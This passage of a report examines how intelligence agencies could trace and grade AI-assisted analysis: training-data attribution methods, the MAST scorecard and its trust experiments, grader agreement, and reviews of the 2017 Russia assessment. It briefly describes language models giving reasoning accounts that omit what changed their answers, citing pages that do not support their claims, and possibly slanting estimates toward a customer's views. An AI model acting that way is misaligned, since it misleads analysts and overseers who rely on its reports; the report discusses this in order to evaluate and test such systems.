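For large language models, even this test takes too much computation. Grosse and colleagues instead compared their estimates with the effect of small adjustments to an already trained model. This checks the calculation but doesn't establish that the estimates match what would happen after retraining. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about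 whether fine-tuning had reached a stable point, and the fact that a change in parameters doesn't always change a model's behaviour.

#### The best results so far

The most accurate method to date is *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). It works backwards through every step of the actual training run to calculate how each example's weight affected the final output, so it doesn't have to assume that training reached a minimum of the model's error. It also holds the sources of randomness in training constant, so its predictions apply to one specific model rather than the average of many possible ones. This suits an analyst, whose answer came from one specific model.

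When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for older methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%.

These results are impressive, but the Gemma test covered only fine-tuning. MAGIC also requires three to five times as much computation as the training for each output it explains. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by combining several outputs in one backward pass and estimating the separate effects afterwards. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters.

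In *MathaMAGICal* (November 2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested MAGIC on small language models they had trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic.

| Part of training traced | Model size | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run of 30,518 steps | 86 million parameters | 0.17–0.22 |
| Four windows of 100 steps | 152 million parameters | 0.86–0.99 |

Over the whole run, the numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, a rate that would multiply them by more than 10⁵⁰ by the end. Almost half the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the numbers prevented this, but the predictions remained close to chance.

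The rankings also differed between training runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random starting point, the optimiser or the number of examples per step, the new ranking of the same data barely correlated with the old one (0.09 at most). Evidence that a harbour report influenced one version of a model is therefore only weak evidence that it influenced the next, even if the developer used the same data.

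Results for whole categories of data were more stable. In a separate test, the model solved none of 200 test problems after the worked examples of arithmetic were removed, but solved 148 after the same amount of data was removed at random. Showing that a model depends on port notices in general may therefore be easier than identifying the notice behind a particular answer.

#### Do different methods agree?

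*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal states, and others compared the meaning or wording of the texts. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data, but methods of different types agreed much less. Agreement also varied by task.

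An analyst could therefore get a different list of "influential" pages by choosing a different tool. An analyst who includes such a list in a report should name the method and say whether anyone has tested it on the model used.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model towards and away from its own answer, then measure which training passages it predicts better or worse as a result. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call finding the most influential data a "fundamental open problem".

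### What makes commercial models harder to trace?

#### Many pages may share the influence

An answer may have no main source to cite. For the questions that Grosse and colleagues put to a 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence. One percent of 10 million passages is 100,000, which is far too many to list in an endnote.

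Individual passages had small effects. In tests on the largest model, few had an influence above 0.1. At that level, adding another copy of the passage to the training data would make the answer about 11% more probable, raising a 20% chance to about 22%.

Copies cause a further problem because influence measures the effect of removing one example. If Norland planted 300 identical false notices, each could have an influence close to zero because the other 299 would remain, even if together they had completely changed the model's answer. Investigators would have to group the copies and estimate the effect of removing them all, but first-order estimates become less accurate when many examples are removed at once.

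#### Access to the model and its data

| Method | What it requires | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The full training data | Which documents contain the same words |
| Influence functions, TRAK and TrackStar | The parameters and the training data | An estimate of which examples mattered |
| MAGIC | The parameters, the data and an exactly repeatable training run | A more accurate estimate for one model, within the limits found so far |

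An agency that uses a commercial model only through the developer's website has none of these things. An agency that downloads the model's parameters could estimate how adding a certain harbour report to the training data would change the answer, but it could not tell whether the developer had already used the report.

A developer could run the trace itself and give the agency the results. This would protect trade secrets, but unless someone independent could check the developer's account of its own data, the agency would have to trust it.

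#### Several stages of training

The influence estimates from Grosse and colleagues cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage. They help explain how the model became able to produce a response, but not why fine-tuning led the finished assistant to produce that one. MAGIC's results on Gemma cover fine-tuning but not pretraining. OLMoTrace searches the data from every stage, but only for words that match the response.

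An early stage of training can also affect what a model learns later. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on computer code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model trained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, while the one trained on web text solved 26. The difference came from the earlier data, so tracing answers only to the arithmetic stage could not explain it.

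For the remark about Varn, pretraining might have supplied the fact that the port freezes, and fine-tuning might have taught the model to write "usually" instead of "sometimes". No current method can reliably measure how much each stage contributed to the sentence.

### What could a report truthfully say?

#### With full access to the data

Suppose the agency uses an open model like OLMo and can search everything it learned from. For the remark about ice, a report could say:

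> The model's training data contains 31 pages stating that Varn freezes in winter, 28 of them copied from a 2009 travel guide. We do not know whether these pages caused the model's statement. A TrackStar estimate gave more weight to weather reports from neighbouring ports, but nobody has tested that estimate by retraining this model.

Anyone with the data can check the count. The detail about copying keeps readers from mistaking one travel guide for 28 independent sources. The analyst should still find a more recent source on the ice, because even a perfect trace would show only where the model got the claim, and the guide might be wrong.

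The agency would overstate the evidence if it wrote, "The model learned this from a 2009 travel guide." To justify that claim, it would need evidence that removing the guide and its copies from the training data would have changed the answer.

#### With a closed commercial model

Here the honest statement is much shorter:

> We found no document that supports this statement. We could not trace it because the developer does not give us access to the model's parameters or training data.

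The analyst should not write that the statement is "based on public web pages", because nobody at the agency has established that. The model's own account of where it learned the fact is not a substitute for tracing the answer to its training data. If the analyst later finds a harbour report that says Varn freezes, they can cite it as evidence for the claim, but not as the origin of the model's answer.

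#### With an answer built mainly on retrieved documents

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes data that shapes an answer through training from data that shapes it through the prompt. The prompt's influence is far easier to test, because removing a document from the prompt requires no retraining.

Suppose the model used 12 port notices to estimate when the icebreaker would be ready. The report could say:

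> The model estimated a 75% chance that the icebreaker will be ready by 31 January. We have read the 12 port notices it used and cite them below. When we removed all 12, its average estimate over ten runs fell to 50%. We do not know how its training affected the way it interpreted the notices.

The fall from 75% to 50% is direct evidence that the notices affected this answer. The agency can get this evidence from a closed model too, if it controls which documents go into the prompt. Removing the notices one at a time could show whether the estimate depended on a single unusual repair.

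If the answer also includes the claim that Varn usually freezes, and nothing in the prompt supports it, the report should add the closed-model statement for that claim only.

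## What happened when ICD 203 was made into a scorecard for AI systems?

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) rates an AI system on nine items, one for each of ICD 203's tradecraft standards. Its developers wanted to help agencies build and buy trustworthy AI tools. In experiments, people gave somewhat higher trust ratings to systems that researchers had designed to score well on MAST, but did not make significantly better decisions with them. The experiments did not test whether those systems deserved the extra trust.

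### How the scorecard came about

*Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019) proposed holding machine outputs to the same standards as human analysis. Three of its five authors worked for the Air Force's research office, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The proposal was mainly for language-processing software, which would carry a label like the one on packaged food, with percentages for qualities such as uncertainty and completeness.

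Some of the proposals were demanding. To meet the sourcing standard, developers would disclose how they had chosen and labelled the training data, and which data most affected a prediction. Nobody can yet reliably identify those data for a large language model. For uncertainty, the tool would fill in a template that gave a result's likelihood and sources in one sentence and a percentage for confidence in the next. This follows ICD 203 in keeping likelihood and confidence separate, but the directive doesn't define what 70% confidence would mean.

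The scorecard came out of the 2019 Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, which DHS's intelligence office sponsored on behalf of ODNI. The program's AI team wrote the MAST checklist, and the program published a report on standards for AI in national security, the Department of Homeland Security's *Ai phase II* (2019). Blasch, Sung and Nguyen adapted the scorecard from the form DHS uses to grade human analysts' work and presented it to other researchers in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021).

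Each item gets a score from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent"). A 3 means the system meets the ICD 203 standard, and a 0 means it provides no information towards meeting it.

### What changed in the translation?

ICD 203 applies to one report at a time, whereas MAST rates a system that may produce thousands of answers. A reviewer can check the endnotes of a report on Norland's fleet, but has to rate a summarising tool on what it usually does. The tool might earn a 3 for sourcing because it links every summary to a document, and still link a claim about the icebreaker to the wrong port notice.

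ICD 203 protects the customer who receives a report, but the person who rates a system under MAST is usually the analyst or officer who works with it. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the customer will learn anything about the AI's part in the report.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, turned the items into questions for users. The table shortens them.

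| Item | How well can the system... | What changed from ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | identify the sources and methods behind its results? | Identifying a source replaces describing its quality and credibility |
| Uncertainty | indicate and explain the uncertainty in its results? | No fixed probability terms, and no separation of likelihood from confidence |
| Distinguishing | distinguish its results from the underlying data? | No mention of assumptions |
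| Alternatives | identify and assess plausible alternative results? | Other outputs of the software can stand in for other explanations of events |
| Relevance | provide information and insight to users? | No mention of implications |
| Logic | help the user understand how it reached its results? | Explaining a process replaces arguing for a conclusion |
| Consistency | show how its results match or differ from earlier analysis? | Little change |
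| Accuracy | make the most accurate judgments the information allows? | Little change, but users who don't know the right answers can't easily rate it |
| Visual | use visual information where it helps? | Little change |

The new logic question has some advantages, because users need to know how software works. But a language model can write a clear account of its reasoning that leaves out whatever changed its answer, and most users would have no way of noticing.

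The detailed criteria behind the questions retain more of ICD 203 than the questions themselves. To earn top marks in *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a tool should state the assumptions it used to fill gaps, identify data that would increase confidence in its results, and indicate which new data would make an alternative more or less likely. These requirements are close to the directive's rules on assumptions and indicators. Users who see only the short questions wouldn't know about these requirements.

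### Scoring a prototype

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen tried MAST on three prototypes. One of them, Association of Chats to Tracks (ACT), links short text messages about activity at a site to moving objects in surveillance video.

| Item | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 3 | Information on credibility, relevance and data is available |
| Uncertainty | 2 | Gives details of the site and clarifies terms used in the chat |
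| Distinguishing | 1 | Training links key words to objects, behaviours and events |
| Alternatives | 0 | Offers no analysis of alternatives |
| Relevance | 2 | Built for a specific user need |
| Logic | 2 | Matches messages to objects by word associations |
| Consistency | 2 | Several case studies verified the similarity |
| Accuracy | 3 | Users can check the timing, likelihood and accuracy by eye |
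| Visual | 2 | Operators have tested the display |

The scores add up to 17 out of 27. Blasch and colleagues considered the zero acceptable because real-time reporting leaves little time to offer options, but this is questionable. Suppose an observer at Varn types "grey truck leaving by the north gate" and two grey trucks leave within a minute. If ACT linked the message to one truck without showing the other, an analyst could follow the wrong vehicle for hours.

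Several of the reasons given for the scores don't support them. Site details and a glossary don't show how likely a match is to be wrong, which is what the uncertainty item covers. Being able to check matches by eye is useful, but it doesn't measure how many are right.

A more elaborate platform, WATCHMAN, scored 25. It received a 3 for alternatives because it provides its "top 20 assessments", although such a list doesn't necessarily show why the second result is less convincing than the first. Blasch was also the lead author of an earlier paper on the platform, so the scoring was not independent.

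The developers call these scores "notional" and based them on earlier publications about the prototypes, without running new tests. Blasch and Sung (2021), in *Standards for the artificial intelligence community*, use the same word for their scoring of another chat-processing tool, and present MAST as a complement to datasheets and model cards. The scores are acceptable as illustrations, but the MAST paper also suggests that a new user could reasonably trust a tool if most of its ratings were "certified". It does not specify who would certify them, and at that point nobody had tested whether a high score was a good reason for trust.

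### How did researchers test it?

DHS paid a group at Arizona State University to evaluate MAST. ASU News' *Trust, but verify* (2023) describes the aim as testing whether MAST effectively measures the trustworthiness of AI systems. In a preliminary study in 2022, Chiou and colleagues compared MAST with established trust questionnaires. Salehi and colleagues then ran two larger experiments with people who do this kind of work professionally. Blasch and Sung co-authored all these studies.

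Both experiments used the same design. The researchers built two versions of a tool, one with features intended to earn high MAST scores and one with only what users needed to finish the task, and randomly assigned each participant to one. Afterwards, participants rated their version on the nine MAST items and filled in two trust questionnaires, one on general trust in automation and one on what people know about a system's performance, process and purpose.

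#### Face matching at airports

The first tool, Facewise, compares the photo on an identity document with a photo supposedly taken at the airport. The researchers recruited 152 security officers at three US airports and excluded six who responded very slowly or had very low accuracy, which left 73 for each version.

For each pair of photos, an officer made an initial judgment, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The basic version recommended only "same" or "different". The richer version added the AI's confidence as a percentage, a warning when its uncertainty was high, a check on whether the document had expired, and a page of details about the training data.

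The researchers deliberately used difficult images, many of them from a database of siblings. The algorithm was right about 56% of the time on these images, compared with 95% on its original test data. The officers knew that the algorithm could make mistakes but not how often.

Some of the added features had little to do with ICD 203. For the item on distinguishing results from data, the richer version could distinguish a valid document from an expired one. This item had the largest difference in the officers' ratings (3.19 against 2.15 out of 4). For the item on alternatives, the richer version displayed the probability that the faces matched and the probability that they didn't, both taken from the confidence figure already on the screen.

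#### A reporting tool for analysts

The second tool, READIT, groups and summarises documents for intelligence analysts. Its designers followed PADTHAI-MM, a method that the Arizona group built around MAST. A team first decides what the tool must do and which MAST scores it should reach. It then proposes features, combines them into mock-ups and asks outsiders to rate the mock-ups. Next, it builds and tests a working prototype. If the ratings or the performance fall short, the team goes back one or more steps.

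The first design, a tool for monitoring social media, was never built. People recruited online rated it after watching a recorded walk-through, without using it themselves, and Cohen and colleagues reported results for 43 of them. The 17 who saw the richer version rated it significantly higher on eight of the nine items and also trusted it more. The design met its MAST targets, but the team abandoned it because feedback from pilot participants and stakeholders strongly suggested that it would not work as a credible prototype, and because they had no suitable dataset to run it on.

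The second design searched fictional news reports for signs of a terrorist plot. Twenty-three DHS intelligence analysts used it, 11 with the richer version and 12 with the basic one. They had about an hour to write a 250-word report on the threat, and some of the documents were intended to mislead them. Two researchers graded the analysts' reports from 1 to 5. They agreed on 74% of the reports and used the lower grade when they disagreed.

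Much of the detail in the MAST criteria was lost between the plan and the working tool. For alternatives, the plan was to present other possible results with their likelihoods and evidence, but the working version let users reorder a chart so that similar topics appeared together. For uncertainty, the tool displayed scores for how well a word fitted a group of documents and how similar two groups were. Neither score shows whether a claim in a summary is true. Analysts did not rate the richer version significantly higher on uncertainty, possibly because they noticed this.

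### Trust, trustworthiness and better decisions

The table gives the average for the richer version first. The figure in brackets is the difference divided by the typical spread of individual results (the standard deviation); 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Facewise | READIT |
|---|---|---|
| MAST total (9–36) | 26.5 v 21.0 (1.0)* | 27.8 v 19.9 (1.5)* |
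| General trust (1–7) | 4.62 v 4.18 (0.4)* | 5.11 v 4.42 (0.7) |
| Trust in performance, process and purpose (1–7) | 4.26 v 4.00 (0.2) | 4.57 v 3.73 (0.6) |
| Task performance | 77% v 75% correct (0.3) | 2.82 v 3.33 out of 5 (−0.3) |

(The MAST totals start at 9 because the experiments scored each item from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3.)

#### Did people trust the systems more?

The officers trusted the richer version of Facewise more on one questionnaire but not significantly more on the other. The analysts' overall trust scores were also higher for the richer version, but with so few people, only the difference on the part about the tool's purpose was statistically significant.

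Participants who gave a system a high MAST score also tended to trust it. Differences in MAST totals accounted for 31–37% of the variation in trust among the officers and about 60% among the analysts. Salehi and colleagues treat this as evidence that MAST is valid, but the same people answered all the questions in one sitting, so anyone who liked the tool may have rated it highly on everything. In the researchers' own analysis, a MAST rating behaved much like an average of trust, benefit, credibility and low risk.

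The individual scores also suggest that users did not apply the items strictly. Officers gave the basic version of Facewise an average of 2.48 for sourcing, about halfway between "fair" and "good", even though it displayed nothing about its sources and the questionnaire stated this. For the richer version, each question came with a description of the features meant to satisfy it, so some of the gap between the versions' scores may reflect what participants had just read.

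Individual users also disagreed widely. For most items on Facewise, the standard deviation was more than 0.8 on a four-point scale, so two officers who had used the same version could easily differ by a full point. Averaging the scores of 73 people reduces the effect of these differences, but an agency that asked only two or three employees to score a product before buying it would get a much less reliable result.

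#### Did they decide better?

The studies found no significant improvement. Officers with the richer version of Facewise took about two seconds longer per decision and were right slightly more often. The result is compatible with no benefit or with a gain of about four percentage points, which would matter at a busy airport.

The analysts' reports provide almost no evidence either way. With groups of 11 and 12 people, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about two points on the five-point scale. Analysts with the richer version took about ten minutes longer on average, and their reports were graded slightly lower, which could easily be due to chance. Salehi and colleagues suspect that some analysts misread one of the charts, thinking that bubble size showed a topic's importance rather than how often it came up.

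Another 2024 analysis of face matching, also led by Cohen, examined how people interacted with the AI. Cohen and colleagues summarise it in *PADTHAI-MM* as showing that these interactions help explain when MAST-inspired features lead to better decisions. An overall average could hide such effects. For example, a confidence figure might help officers who used it to question the AI but not those who ignored it.

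#### Did the systems deserve more trust?

The experiments can't test this, because they changed the interface and kept the underlying algorithms the same. Officers nevertheless rated the richer version of Facewise as more accurate (2.82 against 2.42), and analysts did the same for READIT (3.18 against 1.92). The additional information may have made accuracy easier to judge.

Higher trust is good only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. An officer who trusted Facewise more on the siblings' photos, where it did little better than chance, would have been mistaken. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether trust matched the systems' performance. Their abstract calls the link between MAST and appropriate trust or trustworthiness "an open question". The abstract of an earlier version, *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi,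 Ba and colleagues, 2023), did not include this caveat.

A better test would keep the interface the same and change the algorithm. Half the officers would use the richer version of Facewise with an algorithm that was right 95% of the time, and the other half would use it with one that was right 56% of the time. If both groups gave similar MAST scores, agencies would know that the scorecard measures presentation.

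### Has anyone tried MAST on current language models?

READIT wrote its summaries with PEGASUS, a summarising model from 2020 that can't answer questions about its work. There appears to be no published test of MAST on a modern language model, and little sign that people outside the original group have adopted it. Cohen and colleagues list other applications to air traffic control, satellites and cyberattacks, but Blasch was an author of each. They also accept that the method may need updates as AI changes rapidly.

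Some of the same researchers have turned to studying performance. The Center for Accelerating Operational Efficiency's *CHIMERAS* describes another DHS-funded project, which Cohen leads with the cognitive engineer Nancy Cooke. The researchers treat AI as a teammate and look for ways to improve security screening results.

Language models would make MAST's weaknesses more serious. READIT offered only the explanations its designers had built in, such as a page about its training data. A current model can supply sources, a probability, two alternatives and an account of its reasoning on request. Most users would probably give it high marks, even if many of the pages it cited didn't support its claims, which was a common fault of leading models in Onweller and colleagues' tests.

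MAST could still be useful if agencies replaced some of the opinions with measurements. They could mark sourcing by opening the cited sources, uncertainty by checking the model's probabilities against outcomes, and logic by removing documents to see how the model's conclusions change. Users' opinions would remain the best guide to relevance and visuals, because asking an analyst at Varn's desk is a better way than any test to find out whether a chart of ice conditions is helpful.

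## Can people or machines judge reliably whether a report meets the standards?

ICD 203 can make reports more transparent only if someone can tell when a report fails to meet its standards. In the main published experiment on this, people grading alone often gave the same report quite different marks, but averages of three people's marks were fairly consistent. Researchers know much less about AI graders, or about whether highly graded reports are more accurate.

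### How ODNI grades a report

ODNI's reviewers use a 26-page rating scale that does not appear to be public. Van Gelder, a member of a University of Melbourne research project that has used the scale, describes the November 2015 version. That version gives each tradecraft standard a definition, short instructions for awarding each mark from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent"), and about a page of further guidance.

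The accuracy standard is the exception. Its levels, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", describe how an analyst stated a judgment, not whether it came true. "If the icebreaker is ready, Norland is likely to attempt a landing" would presumably count as conditioned.

Two raters assess each report and agree on the marks, and a third checks their work. They also write comments on each standard, and the results go into a database.

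van Gelder thinks the scale contains a great deal of accumulated wisdom, but has several objections to it. One is that some standards combine separate things. The first covers sources, data and methods, so a rater has to find one mark for a report that describes its sources meticulously and its methods not at all. An AI-assisted report could easily have this fault, with 12 perfect endnotes and no mention of the model that chose the documents.

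Other standards overlap, such as those for analysis of alternatives and logical argumentation. Much intelligence analysis consists of finding the best explanation for the evidence, which requires comparing possible explanations. A report that ignores an obvious alternative could therefore lose marks on both standards.

The scale also doesn't specify whether raters should add up the marks. If they do, a report that scores zero for logic and full marks for everything else gets 21 out of 24 (excluding accuracy, which has no numerical scale). Multiplying the marks would fix that, but a report without charts could then score zero. Van Gelder prefers a rule, such as requiring excellent logic and at least good marks elsewhere for an overall "excellent", though someone still has to choose it. For transparency, a minimum mark on each disclosure standard makes the most sense, because a good chart can't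 make up for an undisclosed source.

Finally, the method takes a lot of work. To check whether an analyst has dealt properly with the alternatives, a rater must first work out what they are, which can be as hard as writing the report. Starting from full marks and deducting points for specific faults would be quicker, but it depends on raters noticing what is missing, and omissions are often the most serious breaches of a disclosure rule.

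### How far do graders agree?

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested the scale on 64 short reports about four invented intelligence problems. The writers included junior analysts, members of the project's software team and people recruited through Facebook. Fifteen people graded every report over four days. All had experience of marking essays and either had a research degree or were working towards one. They first had two hours of training, in which they marked sample reports and resolved their disagreements. The researchers left out the consistency standard because the invented problems had no earlier reports to compare with.

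The researchers measured agreement with the intra-class correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in marks that comes from differences between the reports. The rest comes from the graders, who may be harsh or lenient, or may interpret a standard differently.

Suppose the reports' underlying scores have a variance of 9, and differences between graders add a variance of 16. A single grader's marks then have an ICC of 9 ÷ (9 + 16), or 0.36. Averaging the marks of three independent graders divides the 16 by three and raises the ICC to 0.63. The actual results were close to these values.

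| Graders averaged | ICC | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

Marcoci and colleagues therefore recommend at least three graders. Even then, the 95% interval for different trios ran from 0.42 to 0.80, so some trios would do much worse than average. Dropping the standard on visuals raised the figure for three graders to 0.76, almost as large an improvement as doubling the number of graders.

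ODNI's procedure also involves three people, but the first two discuss and agree on their marks, and the third checks them. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also let one confident rater persuade the other, so the result for independent graders may not apply here.

The graders' complaints matter at least as much as the numbers. They felt that the scale rewarded "box-ticking", such as putting information and judgments under separate headings, even when the writer had separated them badly. One had to give high marks to a report that did not answer the question. Another noted that a report could get "fair" for stating a probability without explanation, but lose marks for explaining it wrongly. That is a bad incentive for a transparency standard, because even a poor explanation gives readers something to challenge.

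None of the graders was an intelligence professional, and the problems were self-contained. Experienced reviewers might agree with each other more, but real reports are harder to judge, and Marcoci and colleagues don't know which effect would be larger.

### Two reviews of the same assessment

In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published an assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Its most disputed judgment was that President Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in it, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

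Two official reviews have examined the assessment's tradecraft. The Senate Intelligence Committee published *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* in April 2020 with the support of its Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman. The committee studied the source documents and held 25 interviews and hearings with more than 40 intelligence officers. The CIA's analysis directorate based its *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) on CIA material already given to congressional investigators.

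Part of the dispute concerns the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports on Trump and Russia that a former British intelligence officer compiled for private clients. The FBI insisted on including it, although CIA analysts strongly objected.

| | Senate committee, 2020 | CIA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Sound, with no significant tradecraft issues | Defensible, with mostly strong tradecraft but serious faults in one judgment |
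| Confidence in "aspired" | Both levels reasonably justified | "High" not justified; "moderate" fits ICD 203 better |
| Alternatives | No formal analysis of competing hypotheses, partly for lack of time | None explored, and some conflicting reports left out |
| Steele dossier | In an annex, and not used to support any judgment | In an annex, but the main text pointed to it as support for "aspired" |
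| Pressure | Analysts felt free to disagree | Authors reported no pressure over conclusions, but the agency heads' involvement weakened the analysis |

The two reviews have more in common than the public argument about them suggests. In both, the reviewers accepted the assessment as a whole and noted that its authors had very little time. The CIA's reviewers praised the assessment's 173 citations of intelligence reports and 74 of open sources, and considered it more rigorous than most intelligence community assessments.

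The CIA has the stronger argument on confidence. According to the assessment's annex, high confidence "generally" meant high-quality information from multiple sources, but its authors had emphasised a single secret report for the "aspired" judgment. However, the Senate Intelligence Committee also found support for that judgment in Russian leaders' public comments and state media. ICD 203 can't settle the question because it doesn't define confidence levels.

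The two accounts of the dossier may describe the same page. Former DNI James Clapper told the Senate Intelligence Committee that no footnote referred to the dossier. The CIA's reviewers objected to the fourth bullet under "aspired" in the main text, which referred readers to the annex. The annex carried a disclaimer that the conclusions did not rely on the material, but a reader who saw the annex listed among the evidence could reasonably have thought that they did.

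The missing alternatives are harder to excuse. The CIA found that the authors had cited part of one credible report but omitted a part suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. They may have been right to give the omitted part little weight, but the fourth standard is meant to let readers see such choices.

An auditor who starts from the endnotes can easily miss omissions like this. Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee spent about 1,400 hours reviewing the assessment and its sources. According to the committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025), they saw only the raw reports that the DNI listed as cited, and could not tell what else had influenced the authors. They found most judgments sound but counted breaches of six standards in the judgment about Putin's preference (Pentchoukov, 2025). They also noted that a memo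 from CIA director John Brennan to President Obama just before the election "made no mention of Putin 'aspiring' for a Trump victory", according to The Daily Signal's *How Obama Admin Turned ‘Unverifiable’ Report Into Russiagate Dynamite*.

The secret report behind that judgment also contained an ambiguous clause. A senior CIA officer said that "five people read it five ways". The CIA's reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the authors' reading was the most consistent with it.

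#### Can either review be trusted?

The Senate review's great strength is its bipartisan support after extensive interviews, but it relied heavily on the people whose work it was judging. The Washington Examiner's *Declassified documents appear to contradict several statements former CIA Director John Brennan* argues that newly released papers appear to contradict several claims that Brennan, one of those witnesses, made to Congress. In a December 2016 email in ODNI's *DNI Clapper to NSA Director Rogers*, the NSA's director warned that his staff weren't fully comfortable with the time they'd had. Clapper replied that "more time is not negotiable".

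The main reason to doubt the CIA review is that Director John Ratcliffe ordered it. He had been a vocal supporter of Trump in Congress, and Stars and Stripes (2025) describes the review as his latest challenge to the agencies' work on Russia. The CIA (2025) says that career professionals with decades of experience carried it out. They praised most of the assessment, which makes it hard to dismiss their criticisms as partisan.

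In *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, DiResta (2025) objects less to the review than to Ratcliffe's claim that it exposed manipulation by intelligence leaders. The reviewers questioned a confidence level but did not dispute that Russia favoured Trump. DNI Tulsi Gabbard went further when she released the House staff's report. According to ODNI, that report showed that the Obama administration had "manufactured" an assessment it knew to be false. Neither the Senate nor the CIA reviewers reached that conclusion.

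Democrats have been selective too. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) cites the CIA review as evidence that the dossier played no role in the conclusions. It quotes the review's praise for the assessment's rigour but omits the criticism that the reference to the dossier weakened the judgment about Putin.

The two reviews suggest that even experienced reviewers with access to the evidence can disagree about how serious a breach is. Two reviews are too few to show how often this happens, and politics may explain part of the difference between them.

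### Could an AI system do the grading?

An AI grader could check every draft before publication, whereas ODNI's reviewers grade a sample afterwards. The CIA plans AI coworkers that would do some of this checking by comparing drafts with tradecraft standards.

A US Air Force unit has asked, through Air University, how to verify that language models comply with requirements for objectivity, independence from political considerations, and traceability to sources. A reviewer can check traceability by opening the sources, but can't detect a political slant from one report. To test for slant, an agency could give the model the same documents many times and change only the customer's views. If the model consistently estimated a higher chance of an invasion when the customer wanted to send ships to Skerry Island, it would fail the test of independence.

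That would test a model as an author rather than as a grader. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how closely a current model's marks on the nine standards match those of trained human graders. Researchers have used models for narrower grading tasks, but there are some reasons for caution. Onweller and colleagues hand-checked only a small sample of their model's decisions about citations, and the two automated methods in *Lie to Me* disagreed about how much of the same reasoning was faithful.

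Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, found a similar gap in a survey of 74 studies. More than 20 of the studies raised the problem of AI systems inventing information, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system did so. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. Researchers had focused on collecting and analysing information and had paid much less attention to verifying and reporting it. They had no shared benchmark for comparing systems, and they tested AI agents only where nobody was trying to deceive the agents.

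The choice of test also mattered. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. But on CyberThreat-Eval, which is based on real analysts' work, no model tested met the analysts' standards for describing complex attackers or writing reports. Palmieri and colleagues add that scores based on matching words can overrate a model on realistic tasks. Newer models may do much better, but a grader that checks for the right phrases could still overrate them.

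Some checks hardly need a language model, because ordinary software can find a missing endnote or a sentence that states both a confidence level and a likelihood. Other checks require knowledge from outside the report. For example, a grader has to think of the most plausible alternative to notice that an analyst has omitted it.

#### Why consistent AI graders could still be wrong

If an agency treats three runs of the same model as three graders and averages their marks, any error that every run repeats will remain in the average. In the earlier example, the reports' quality has a variance of 9 and the grader's errors a variance of 16. If half of the error variance comes from a fixed weakness in the model, such as giving higher marks to reports with tidy headings, the runs have an ICC of (9 + 8) ÷ 25, or 0.68. This is much higher than the ICC for people (0.37), but only 36% of the variation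 in any one run's marks reflects quality. Averaging more runs cannot raise this share above 53%.

The danger is greatest when the same model writes and grades a report. A model that misses an assumption while drafting may miss it again while checking. Language models can also easily produce the headings and stock phrases that the human graders complained about rewarding.

To test an AI grader fairly, researchers could take 100 sound reports and introduce faults into half of them, for example by deleting a source's descriptor or changing "likely" to "very likely" without new evidence. They could then count the faults the AI grader caught and its false alarms, and compare the results with those of three people grading the same reports. Until someone does this, an AI grader is better used to point out possible faults to a human reviewer than to certify that a report has none.

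### Are reports with higher grades more accurate?

Nobody has published good evidence that reports that meet the standards are more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues leave the question open and cite earlier doubts about whether compliance produces better estimates. In their data, marks for accuracy correlated only weakly with the other marks (0.19, compared with 0.53 for logic). Even a strong correlation would not have settled the question, because graders based the accuracy marks on how clearly the writers stated their conclusions.

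Van Gelder describes a separate study in which marks from the rating scale broadly matched assessments that members of the research team made using a different method. This suggests that the scale captures something experts recognise as good reasoning, although these experts came from the same project and did not compare forecasts with events.

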